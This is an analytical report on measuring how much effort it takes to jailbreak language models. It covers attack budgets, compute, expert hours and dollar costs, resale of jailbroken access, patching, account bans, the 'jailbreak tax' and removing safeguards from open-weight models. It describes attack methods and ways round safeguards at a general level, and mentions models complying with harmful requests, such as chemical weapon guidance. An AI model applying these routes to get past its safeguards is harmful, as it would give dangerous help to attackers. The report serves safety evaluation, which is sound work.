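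Attack success also depends on how the tester arranges the tries. On one model, an attack that used a fictional scenario succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one reply each, while an attack that kept rewriting the request succeeded on 64 percent with five separate searches of up to five rounds. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed the first attack five replies per request and limited the second to a single search of up to five rounds. The first attack's success rate rose to 66 percent and the second's fell to 16 percent. Because the second attack lost both tries and fresh starting points, the experiment can't show which loss mattered more. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance, but a swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead is very large.

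The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the budget grows, even when the protocol stays the same. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the other. Success rates at only one budget would have misled anyone choosing which attack to defend against first.

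Biroli's results suggest that changing the judge affects the curve's height more than its shape. One automated judge marked 4.4 percent of a model's replies as harmful and another marked 0.3 percent. A person who reviewed a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with 14 percent of the first judge's verdicts of harm and 79 percent of the second's. The log-normal law predicted the results well under either judge, but with different constants. A tester can therefore extrapolate accurately from a judge's verdicts even if most of the replies it marks as harmful are harmless.

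For others to interpret or compare a success-by-budget curve, the tester has to report the conditions behind it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend most of the following, and the problems with extrapolation supply the rest:

- what counts as a success, and whether the rate counts replies or requests with at least one success;
- which requests the tester used, how they were chosen, and how many never broke;
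- the version and settings of the model, and what the attacker could see or change;
- how many replies the attack could use per request, how it divided them among separate searches, when it stopped, and how much help it had from other models;
- whether later tries depended on earlier replies;
- which judge decided success, how often it disagreed with people, and whether the attack used the same judge to guide its search;
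- the success rate of the plain request, repeated the same number of times;
- how much the results varied when the tester repeated the whole experiment;
- where the measurements stop and the extrapolation begins, and which law the tester fitted.

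## Effort in computation, expert time and money

A success-by-budget curve that measures budget in tries counts every try equally, even though one might be a ready-made message that costs a fraction of a cent and another might keep a graphics card busy for a minute or take an expert an afternoon. To compare such different attacks, testers measure effort in computation, hours of work or money.

### Computation

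Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A model with N parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs about

2 × N × L

operations to process L tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 teraFLOPs (3.5 trillion operations) to write a reply of 250 tokens. The count is the same on any hardware, whereas running time can vary enormously. It also puts every part of an attack on one scale, including any second model that rewrites the requests and the judge that scores the replies.

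The researchers run an attack with a limit of λ steps per request, stopping early on any request where it succeeds. They record the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, R(λ), and the average computation it uses per request, C(λ). They then raise λ and plot R against C to draw what they call a risk-compute curve. If each attempt used 10 teraFLOPs, the curves for the two models asked to write a defamatory article would reach 100 percent at 10 teraFLOPs for the model that complied at once and at 100 teraFLOPs for the other.

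One summary of the curve is the compute to 50 percent success, which is the value of C at the smallest step limit that breaks at least half the requests. Because C is an average over all requests, including failures, an attacker who breaks exactly half of them uses twice this much compute per broken request. If the attack never reaches 50 percent within the budget, the researchers record the compute as infinite.

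The other summary, average efficiency, is meant to show how much success an attack gains per unit of computation. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation spent, which gives the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1. The published values are in success per teraFLOP, so they must come from a different calculation. Most are close to 0.5 divided by the computation needed to reach 50 percent success, so they add little for attacks that reach that level. They are more useful for comparing attacks that fall short of it. On one model, two attacks both stayed below 50 percent, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

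The experiment tested three attacks on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed each attack ten steps. The main results come from 200 HarmBench requests, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. The first attack uses gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would change the output) to adjust text added to the request, which requires the model's weights. The second, PAIR, has another model keep rewriting the request. The third puts the request into ready-made templates.

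| Teraflops to 50 percent success | Gradient attack | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The effort required rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for templates between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against high-effort attacks and little against low-effort ones.

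The compute formulas suggest that the gradient attack may need more computation on larger targets even if they are no harder to fool. Each step takes about as much computation as running the target 131 times, so a target 14 times as large requires nearly 14 times as much computation per step. By contrast, much of the template attack's computation doesn't depend on the target's size, because an 8-billion-parameter judge processes every reply. Even over ten steps, the smallest target could account for only about 3 of the 8.2 teraFLOPs, and the judge must account for the rest.

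Dividing the totals by a rough estimate for each step suggests that both attacks needed about one step on the small model and two on the large one. (This assumes that the judge read about 500 tokens each time. The paper gives about 2,000, but a single verdict would then exceed every template figure in the table.) After all ten steps, the gradient attack had broken fewer requests on the larger model than templates had, 73 percent compared with 94 percent. But the difference between 20 and 2.8 mostly reflects how much it takes to run each model.

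Extra safety training of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the effort needed to break it by 43 percent with PAIR and 16 percent with templates. But it reduced the effort needed with the gradient attack, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36 to 67 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had trained on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient attack produces. With templates, breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much effort for harassment, the best-protected category, as for cybercrime, the least protected.

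The computation needed for an attack also depends on the model's stage of training. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has published versions from several stages. Breaking half the requests with templates took 52.4 teraFLOPs after the first stage of instruction training, but only 25.7 after the last. A developer who tested the early version and released the final one would overestimate the computation needed by a factor of about two.

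The judge may also have made some attacks seem to take less effort than they did. In one published example, PAIR began with a request for help in downloading pirated files without getting caught. After ten steps it had changed this to a request for a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. The judge received only the rewritten request, so it couldn't detect that the request no longer matched the original goal.

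None of these requirements would stop a real attacker. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. Anyone able to run it has the model's weights and could remove the refusals instead. The attack is more useful for preparing text on an open model to use against a closed one. When the researchers simulated this by preparing text on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and sending it to an 8-billion-parameter one, the success rate levelled off at 15 percent as they added computation.

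### Expert time

Often, only a person who works out a new approach can defeat the strongest commercial safeguards, and counting computer operations does not measure that work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore times how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In these tests, they took 10 minutes on an older system and more than seven hours on a newer one, a fortyfold difference.

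Davies, who leads the team, gives other times that vary almost as much. The team took between 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different companies. On one model, it needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because the developer had concentrated its safeguards on a narrow set of biology requests. A company can therefore report strong safeguards in good faith while people on social media show that the same model is easy to jailbreak.

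A newer result shows similar resistance outside biology. The Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not confirm how well the changes worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test.

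Some published figures instead add up the hours of many people. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic puts around its models, with only one full success. That total can't be compared with seven hours of one specialist's time, because it includes the hours of everyone who failed. It also gives a very imprecise estimate of the average number of hours per success. Even if every hour had offered the same chance of success, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average would run from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

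The Institute's own times appear to come from single searches, so luck affects them too. If a search is equally likely to succeed in any minute, two equally strong systems would produce times that differ by a factor of 40 or more about once in 20 comparisons. The fortyfold difference alone is therefore only moderate evidence that the newer system was stronger. The evidence is much more convincing because a public attack was enough to defeat the older system, but the team had to invent something to defeat the newer one.

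The number of hours also depends heavily on who is testing. The ten minutes included finding and applying the public attack, but not the time somebody else had spent inventing it. The seven hours came from a team with long practice. Davies says attackers have become more sophisticated each time the defences have improved. If a team has become twice as fast over a year, a safeguard that takes it five hours now is stronger than one that took it five hours at the start of that year. The team could correct for this by timing itself again on an old system, provided the system is still available and the testers don't remember how they broke it.

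### Average cost in dollars

FAR.AI measures effort by what an attacker would pay for access to the model. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) composed another 500 by hand.

The researchers tested the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every variant on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. A variant first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested the remaining variants on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75 percent as universal jailbreaks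 in that domain.

| | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert variants | Average cost of one, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

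Expertise lowered the effort. On Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of random variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2 percent and 46 percent. Someone with the expert's list would probably succeed within one or two tries. Across the two models' domains, the expert's variants did best where random ones did well, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found different ones.

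The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one of these results by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain tested. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random variants nor the expert's produced a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

### The modelled cost of a first jailbreak

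An attacker usually needs only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model what a careful attacker would spend before finding it. This attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order. Each one gets a cheap screen of eight requests, and those that succeed on at least four get a longer test of 103 requests in total. The attacker stops at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75 percent. The formula is

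cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × near-duplicate factor.

The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens used and the provider's rates. Each candidate gets eight screening requests, and those that pass get another 95, for a total of 103. If a share s of candidates pass, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s.

The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. Timm and colleagues discount unreliable candidates when estimating how many will pass. A candidate that works on half the requests or fewer counts as zero, and one that works on at least 90 percent counts as fully reliable.

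Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, and of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass the screen and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through about 50 candidates, at a cost of about $44. If the near-duplicate factor is 2, the modelled cost is about $88. Without the screen, the attacker would average 103 attempts per candidate, and the modelled cost would be $515. The saving is similar in the actual estimates. For chemical requests on Grok 4.5, screening cuts the modelled cost from $719 to $102.

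A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak with a 75 percent success rate from one with 85 percent, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80 percent chance of recognising the stronger. But that calculation assumes a pass mark of about 85 successes out of 103, whereas the modelled attacker accepts 78. At that lower mark, before any discount for unreliability, a jailbreak with a success rate of exactly 75 percent would pass nearly half the time.

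| Modelled cost | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

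Biology is the only domain in which random search failed on all four models. All four providers also blocked at least 80 percent of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. The providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked no plain explosives requests at that stage, and both models took little effort to break in that domain.

These modelled costs differ from the averages described earlier. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the modelled cost is $206 and the average is $24. FAR.AI's own funnel also ran the survivors on at least 72 requests, so the longer confirmation test can't explain most of the gap. Much of the gap probably comes from the near-duplicate factor.

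That factor measures how many components the successful jailbreaks share. For ten equally good jailbreaks, it ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. If every pair shares half of its combined components, the factor is 5.5 and the ten count as 1.8 separate jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is more exposed, and therefore takes less effort to break, than a model with one weakness in ten versions.

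The argument is wrong for the attacker it describes. Someone who tries 1,000 candidates in random order, 20 of which work, reaches the first working one after about 48 tries on average, whether the 20 are unrelated or near-copies of each other. The factor therefore shouldn't raise the attacker's expected cost, though it might help predict how much a developer would have to repair, since one fix could stop all the near-copies.

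Strangely, Timm and colleagues also find that the modelled cost of a jailbreak falls as they raise the reliability cut-off from 60 to 90 percent, even though fewer candidates qualify. Their formula always requires enough samples to distinguish the cut-off from a success rate ten points higher, which takes 142 samples at a cut-off of 60 percent and only 25 at 90 percent. The saving from confirming a jailbreak with fewer samples outweighs the added cost of a longer search.

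Other settings, such as the number of requests in the screen, also have large effects on the estimates. Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains is $122 with a screen of three requests, $164 with eight and $323 with thirty. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the medians are $285, $393 and $979. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more dependable than the amounts. The estimates exclude wages and development costs, and cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak, not its reuse.

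### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with a limit from the statistical rule of three.

If 1,000 random variants all fail, the share of all possible variants that would work is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the share were higher, a search of 1,000 would find at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. When n random variants all fail, the limit is about 3/n.

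Many jailbreaks could still work within this limit. The pool contains more than 100 million variants, so a 0.3 percent success rate would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. The limit is also much weaker for any one type of attack. FAR.AI spread its random sample evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 variants each, so up to about 7 percent of the variants of a given strategy could work. The rule doesn't apply to the expert's 500 variants, which were not a random sample, or to any attack that the 67 components can't produce.

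Timm and colleagues convert the limit into a dollar figure by assuming that 3 of the 1,000 candidates would work, so an attacker would have to try about 333. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95 percent confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. But this figure is for the average attacker, and if 0.3 percent of candidates worked, about one attacker in 20 would find a working one within the first 17 tries.

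The figure of $14,200 also doesn't follow from the published formula. If few candidates pass an eight-request screen, an attacker who uses it makes little more than 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, so the minimum cost should fall to around a tenth. But the published estimate is $14,200 with no screen, $13,900 with a one-request screen and $14,200 with an eight-request screen. It falls to $12,500 only when the screen is strict enough to reject some good jailbreaks too. These estimates would make sense if they were calculated with nearly every candidate passing the screen, but that would be an odd assumption for models on which nothing worked.

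The minimum is also the same for every model, although their providers charge different prices. With 103 attempts on each of 333 candidates, $14,200 works out to about 41 cents per attempt. The random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most about 9 cents each. At that price, the minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 would be about $3,100 even without a screen. Neither calculation includes a near-duplicate factor, which has no clear meaning when there are no successes to compare.

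Timm and colleagues do not explain why the minimums are equal or why screening does not affect them. Until they do, "over $14,200" is best understood as "none found in 1,000 random variants". The claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold also mixes two measures, comparing the average cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 with this modelled minimum for the strongest models. Using modelled costs for both, with the median of $164 for Grok 4.5, the ratio is at least 87, but it would be much smaller if the minimum is too high.

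### Jailbreaks that the test could miss

Three automated evaluators decided whether each reply complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. They did not check whether the information was accurate. When their decisions were checked against human labels for 600 replies, the evaluators had marked 2.3 percent of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks.

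A miss rate that high makes the 75 percent cut-off much stricter. If the misses were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would score about 76 percent on average and fail the final test about a third of the time. In biology, where the evaluators missed 33 percent of real jailbreaks, a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 percent and pass less than 10 percent of the time. The misses are probably not spread evenly, since hundreds of variants passed on Grok 4.5, but they could still help explain why random search found nothing in biology.

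Timm and colleagues accept that the evaluators may have missed some universal jailbreaks, but say that error rates across models indicate this did not affect the comparison. However, they have no miss rate for the developers of the two strongest models, because people checked 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks that the evaluators could have missed.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because a search against a live model is too expensive to repeat for every variant and request. This omission matters most for the most robust models. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against these models, while fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. According to AISI, automated search has already lowered the running cost of finding a universal jailbreak to about $330 for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and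 $210 for a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5, although developing the search took months.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, whose cybersecurity safeguards the Institute had broken in six hours. None of the 1,500 variants was a universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference. But even at $500 an hour, six hours of a specialist's time would cost $3,000, far less than the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI gives when its search finds nothing.

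## What the cost of finding a jailbreak leaves out

Figures such as six hours of a specialist's time or thousands of dollars in model fees measure the effort of finding a jailbreak once. The person who then misuses the model may need far less time and money, because someone else found the jailbreak, or more, because the provider keeps closing their accounts. They may also get worse answers than the model normally gives, or switch to a different model.

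### Sharing and resale

If a jailbreak costs D to find and u each time someone uses it, and n people use it once each, the cost per person is

D/n + u.

If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find (D) and $5 to use (u), a lone user pays $10,005, while a thousand people who split the discovery cost equally pay $15 each. Sharing lowers the effort per act of misuse, and with enough users each person's share of the discovery cost is close to zero.

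Criminals already sell something like this. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, examines Kriminal, a website that rents out an "unfiltered" AI for $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message. The site's own code lists xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats, and the model is given standing instructions to ignore its safeguards, though Kriminal's operators deny that it is a jailbreak of somebody else's model. Customers need no skill and never handle a jailbreak themselves.

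Kriminal advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if a jailbreak cost $10,000 to find, that would come to about $4.35 per user. These figures, which the seller may have inflated, also work out to only about eight messages per user, well short of the dozens of queries Anthropic expects a weapons project to need.

CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two similar products sold on hacking forums. In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox found someone on the messaging service Telegram who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no one on Telegram offering jailbreaks for the stronger Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

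Resale is therefore well documented, but nobody seems to have measured what a working jailbreak sells for or how many people typically share one. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't provide this information because, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, they estimate the effort of finding a jailbreak, not its market price.

### How patching limits reuse

A thousand people can share a jailbreak only if it works for long enough. Suppose 20 people a day start using the $10,000 jailbreak. If the developer blocks it after 50 days, a thousand people will have used it, at a cost of $15 each. Blocking it after two days would limit it to 40 people and raise the cost to $255 each.

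Patching also raises the effort needed for a long project. If the work takes twelve weeks and each jailbreak lasts two weeks before the developer patches it, the attacker needs six jailbreaks. Finding them costs $60,000 if each is as hard to find as the first, though it could cost much less if the developer's fixes are narrow.

An attacker can make a jailbreak last longer by keeping it secret, but then the effort of finding it is spread over fewer users. Selling access is a compromise, but the jailbreak can still leak. When ThreatDown asked Kriminal what instructions it ran under, the service printed them in full, so xAI could presumably have obtained them the same way.

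How fast developers patch jailbreaks is mostly unknown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies set their own timelines for fixes and don't promise to act on reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish each model's time to fix, which is needed to estimate how many people can share a jailbreak before it is patched.

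Reusing an old jailbreak saves a lot of work if nobody has fixed it. *Security Stress Test* reports that the public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15 minutes of effort, while two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and worked no better. DeepSeek can't patch the copies of the model's weights that people have already downloaded.

### Bans and the price of a new account

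Suppose each flagged attempt carries a 1 percent chance that the provider bans the account. The chance that one account survives 700 flagged attempts is 0.99^700, or about 0.1 percent. That would stop almost anyone who can't get a second account. But 700 attempts lead to only seven bans on average, so an attacker who can replace banned accounts needs about seven new ones.

If b is the chance of a ban per flagged attempt and A is the price of a new account, n flagged attempts add on average

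n × b × A

to the cost of the attack. (The product b × A is one way to set the penalty in the formula that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed for flagged queries.) For 700 attempts:

| Price of a new account | Added cost if 1% of flags lead to a ban | Added cost if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 | $70 |
| $100 | $700 | $7,000 |
| $1,000 | $7,000 | $70,000 |

How much monitoring raises an attacker's effort depends on the price of a new identity. If a provider makes its bans ten times as likely, the attack costs $63 more when accounts cost $1 each, and $63,000 more when they cost $1,000. Better identity checks could therefore raise the attacker's effort more than a better detector would.

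That price is probably low at the moment. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data collected by malware from 5,871 computers and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of login tokens that still worked for major technology and AI providers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes brokers selling access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A new account can even be worth more than it costs. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on a service that says it can sell Claude cheaply because it uses free credits meant for new customers, such as $100 from Amazon's cloud business. These reports show that a market exists, but nobody seems to have measured A, the price of an account good enough for sustained misuse.

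An attacker who is caught may lose the jailbreak as well as the account, and may face arrest. Price lists for accounts don't include these risks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

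Resellers shield their customers from some of this risk. Kriminal takes cryptocurrency and doesn't check who is paying, and ThreatDown points out that each company supplying part of the service sees only that part. But the customers all depend on the reseller's accounts, so a single ban could interrupt service for many of them at once.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may find that the model has become worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

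jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the model's accuracy on a topic when nothing stops it from answering, and J is its accuracy when jailbroken, leaving out any questions it still refuses. If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent, the tax is 25 percent.

Harmful answers are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. Of the eight jailbreaks they tested, some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by up to 92 percent. The largest version of Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, so greater capability did not seem to reduce the loss.

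Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions, and for each jailbreak kept the best result from ten ways of asking. The average tax was 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

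The two results may differ because the studies tested different jailbreaks. In Zhu and colleagues' set, 19 of the 28 disguised the request in a code, and part of the trend comes from stronger models being better at decoding. The highest taxes that Nikolić and colleagues measured came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request, and Zhu and colleagues tested no such attacks. If rewriting garbles a question, even a stronger model may not be able to recover what the attacker meant to ask.

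The 7.7 percent average is also somewhat misleading, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. The strongest one that still does is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated search. It got between 92 and 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. The next best attack got 84 percent past on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 percent.

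An attacker who can recognise a right answer can make up for the tax by asking again. This takes about 8 percent more questions if the tax is 7.7 percent, and about 50 percent more if it is 33.1 percent. The tax lowers the chance of success more on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and the attacker can't spot mistakes. The whole task succeeds 60 percent of the time without a jailbreak, 27 percent with a tax of 7.7 percent on each step, and 1 percent with a tax of 33.1 percent.

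Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that jailbreaks reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out a task as an agent instead of answering a question, and some of the same jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average.

The jailbreak tax raises true effort, and researchers have measured it more carefully than they have resale or bans. But the measurements use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and the recent ones come mainly from a single family of models. *Security Stress Test* offers some support from outside that family, reporting that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. That seems right, because the best attacks barely reduce a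 model's ability.

### The cheapest adequate model

An attacker needs less effort if they can switch to whichever adequate model is easiest to defeat. How much less depends on how far the poorly protected models lag behind the well-protected ones.

For cyberattacks, the lag between closed and open-weight models is short and shrinking. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports measurements by the UK AI Security Institute in which two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a closed model is the first to reach some level of skill, its safeguards can keep that skill from a determined attacker only until a less protected model catches up.

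A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why the word "adequate" matters. The Institute and its American counterpart tested it in July 2026 on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any offensive work. An attacker therefore needs to jailbreak a closed model only for work that Kimi K3 cannot do, such as the later steps of the simulated attack.

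### Removing safeguards from open weights

Some measurements show how little effort it takes to strip an open-weight model of its refusals. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* cites an earlier result in which less than $200 of further training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 percent.

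Most users don't need to do even this much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many people lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but anyone can download a model that someone else has already altered. The creator of the tool that the Financial Times used says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

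Closed models are vulnerable too if the provider lets customers train them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20.

Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist such retraining, and they measure success in training steps, which are small adjustments of the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to get than computing time, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much that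 would hinder an attacker.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data before training a model. UK AISI reports that this can be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of that resistance is real. Many different sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds, so the number of training steps needed to retrain a model for harmful use depends partly on which set the developer happened to release.

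They retrained a filtered and an unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology for 293 steps:

| Accuracy after retraining | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered model, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered model, equivalent weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance is an artefact of how its developers wrote down the weights. This claim is stronger than their results support. On new questions, which better test whether a model has regained knowledge, changing the weights closed only about three fifths of the gap. They also sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, and each average comes from only three runs.

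Their mathematical result is more reliable. They construct a model whose internal representation has zero mutual information with the forbidden answers, but which learns those answers in a single training step. So even if a developer has removed all the dangerous information from a model, they can't conclude from that alone that putting it back will be slow.

Altering a model's weights can damage it, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes, but an attacker still gains from using a larger model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, scores a model by multiplying its accuracy on hazardous biology questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. After safeguards were removed, this score rose with size across Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

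For the largest open models, running the altered copy is likely to cost far more than altering it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on home hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier and warns that it falls as soon as someone with enough machines hosts a stripped version and sells accounts. The customers would split the cost of the hardware, as Kriminal's customers split the cost of a jailbreak, and the host would have no reason to ban them.

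## Forecasting misuse from measured effort

To forecast how much a model will be misused, a tester needs to know several quantities besides the effort it takes to jailbreak the model, and most of them are harder to measure than effort.

### The chain from effort to harm

A simple forecast of one year's harm is

expected harm = n × P × u × D,

where n is the number of attempts people make, P is the share of attempts that defeat the safeguard, u is the uplift (here, how much the model's help raises the chance of causing the harm), and D is the damage if the attempt succeeds. P depends on the attackers as well as the safeguard:

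P = Σ w(b) · S(b),

where w(b) is the share of attackers with budget b, and S(b) is the chance of defeating the safeguard on that budget.

| Quantity | Main source of an estimate |
|---|---|
| n, attempts per year | Past cases and expert judgement |
| w(b), attackers' budgets and skill | Expert judgement |
| S(b), chance of defeating the safeguard | **Measured attacker effort** |
| u, uplift | Tests of the model and trials with people |
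| D, damage | Past disasters and expert judgement |

Measures of effort inform only S(b), and testers often have to extrapolate even that to larger budgets.

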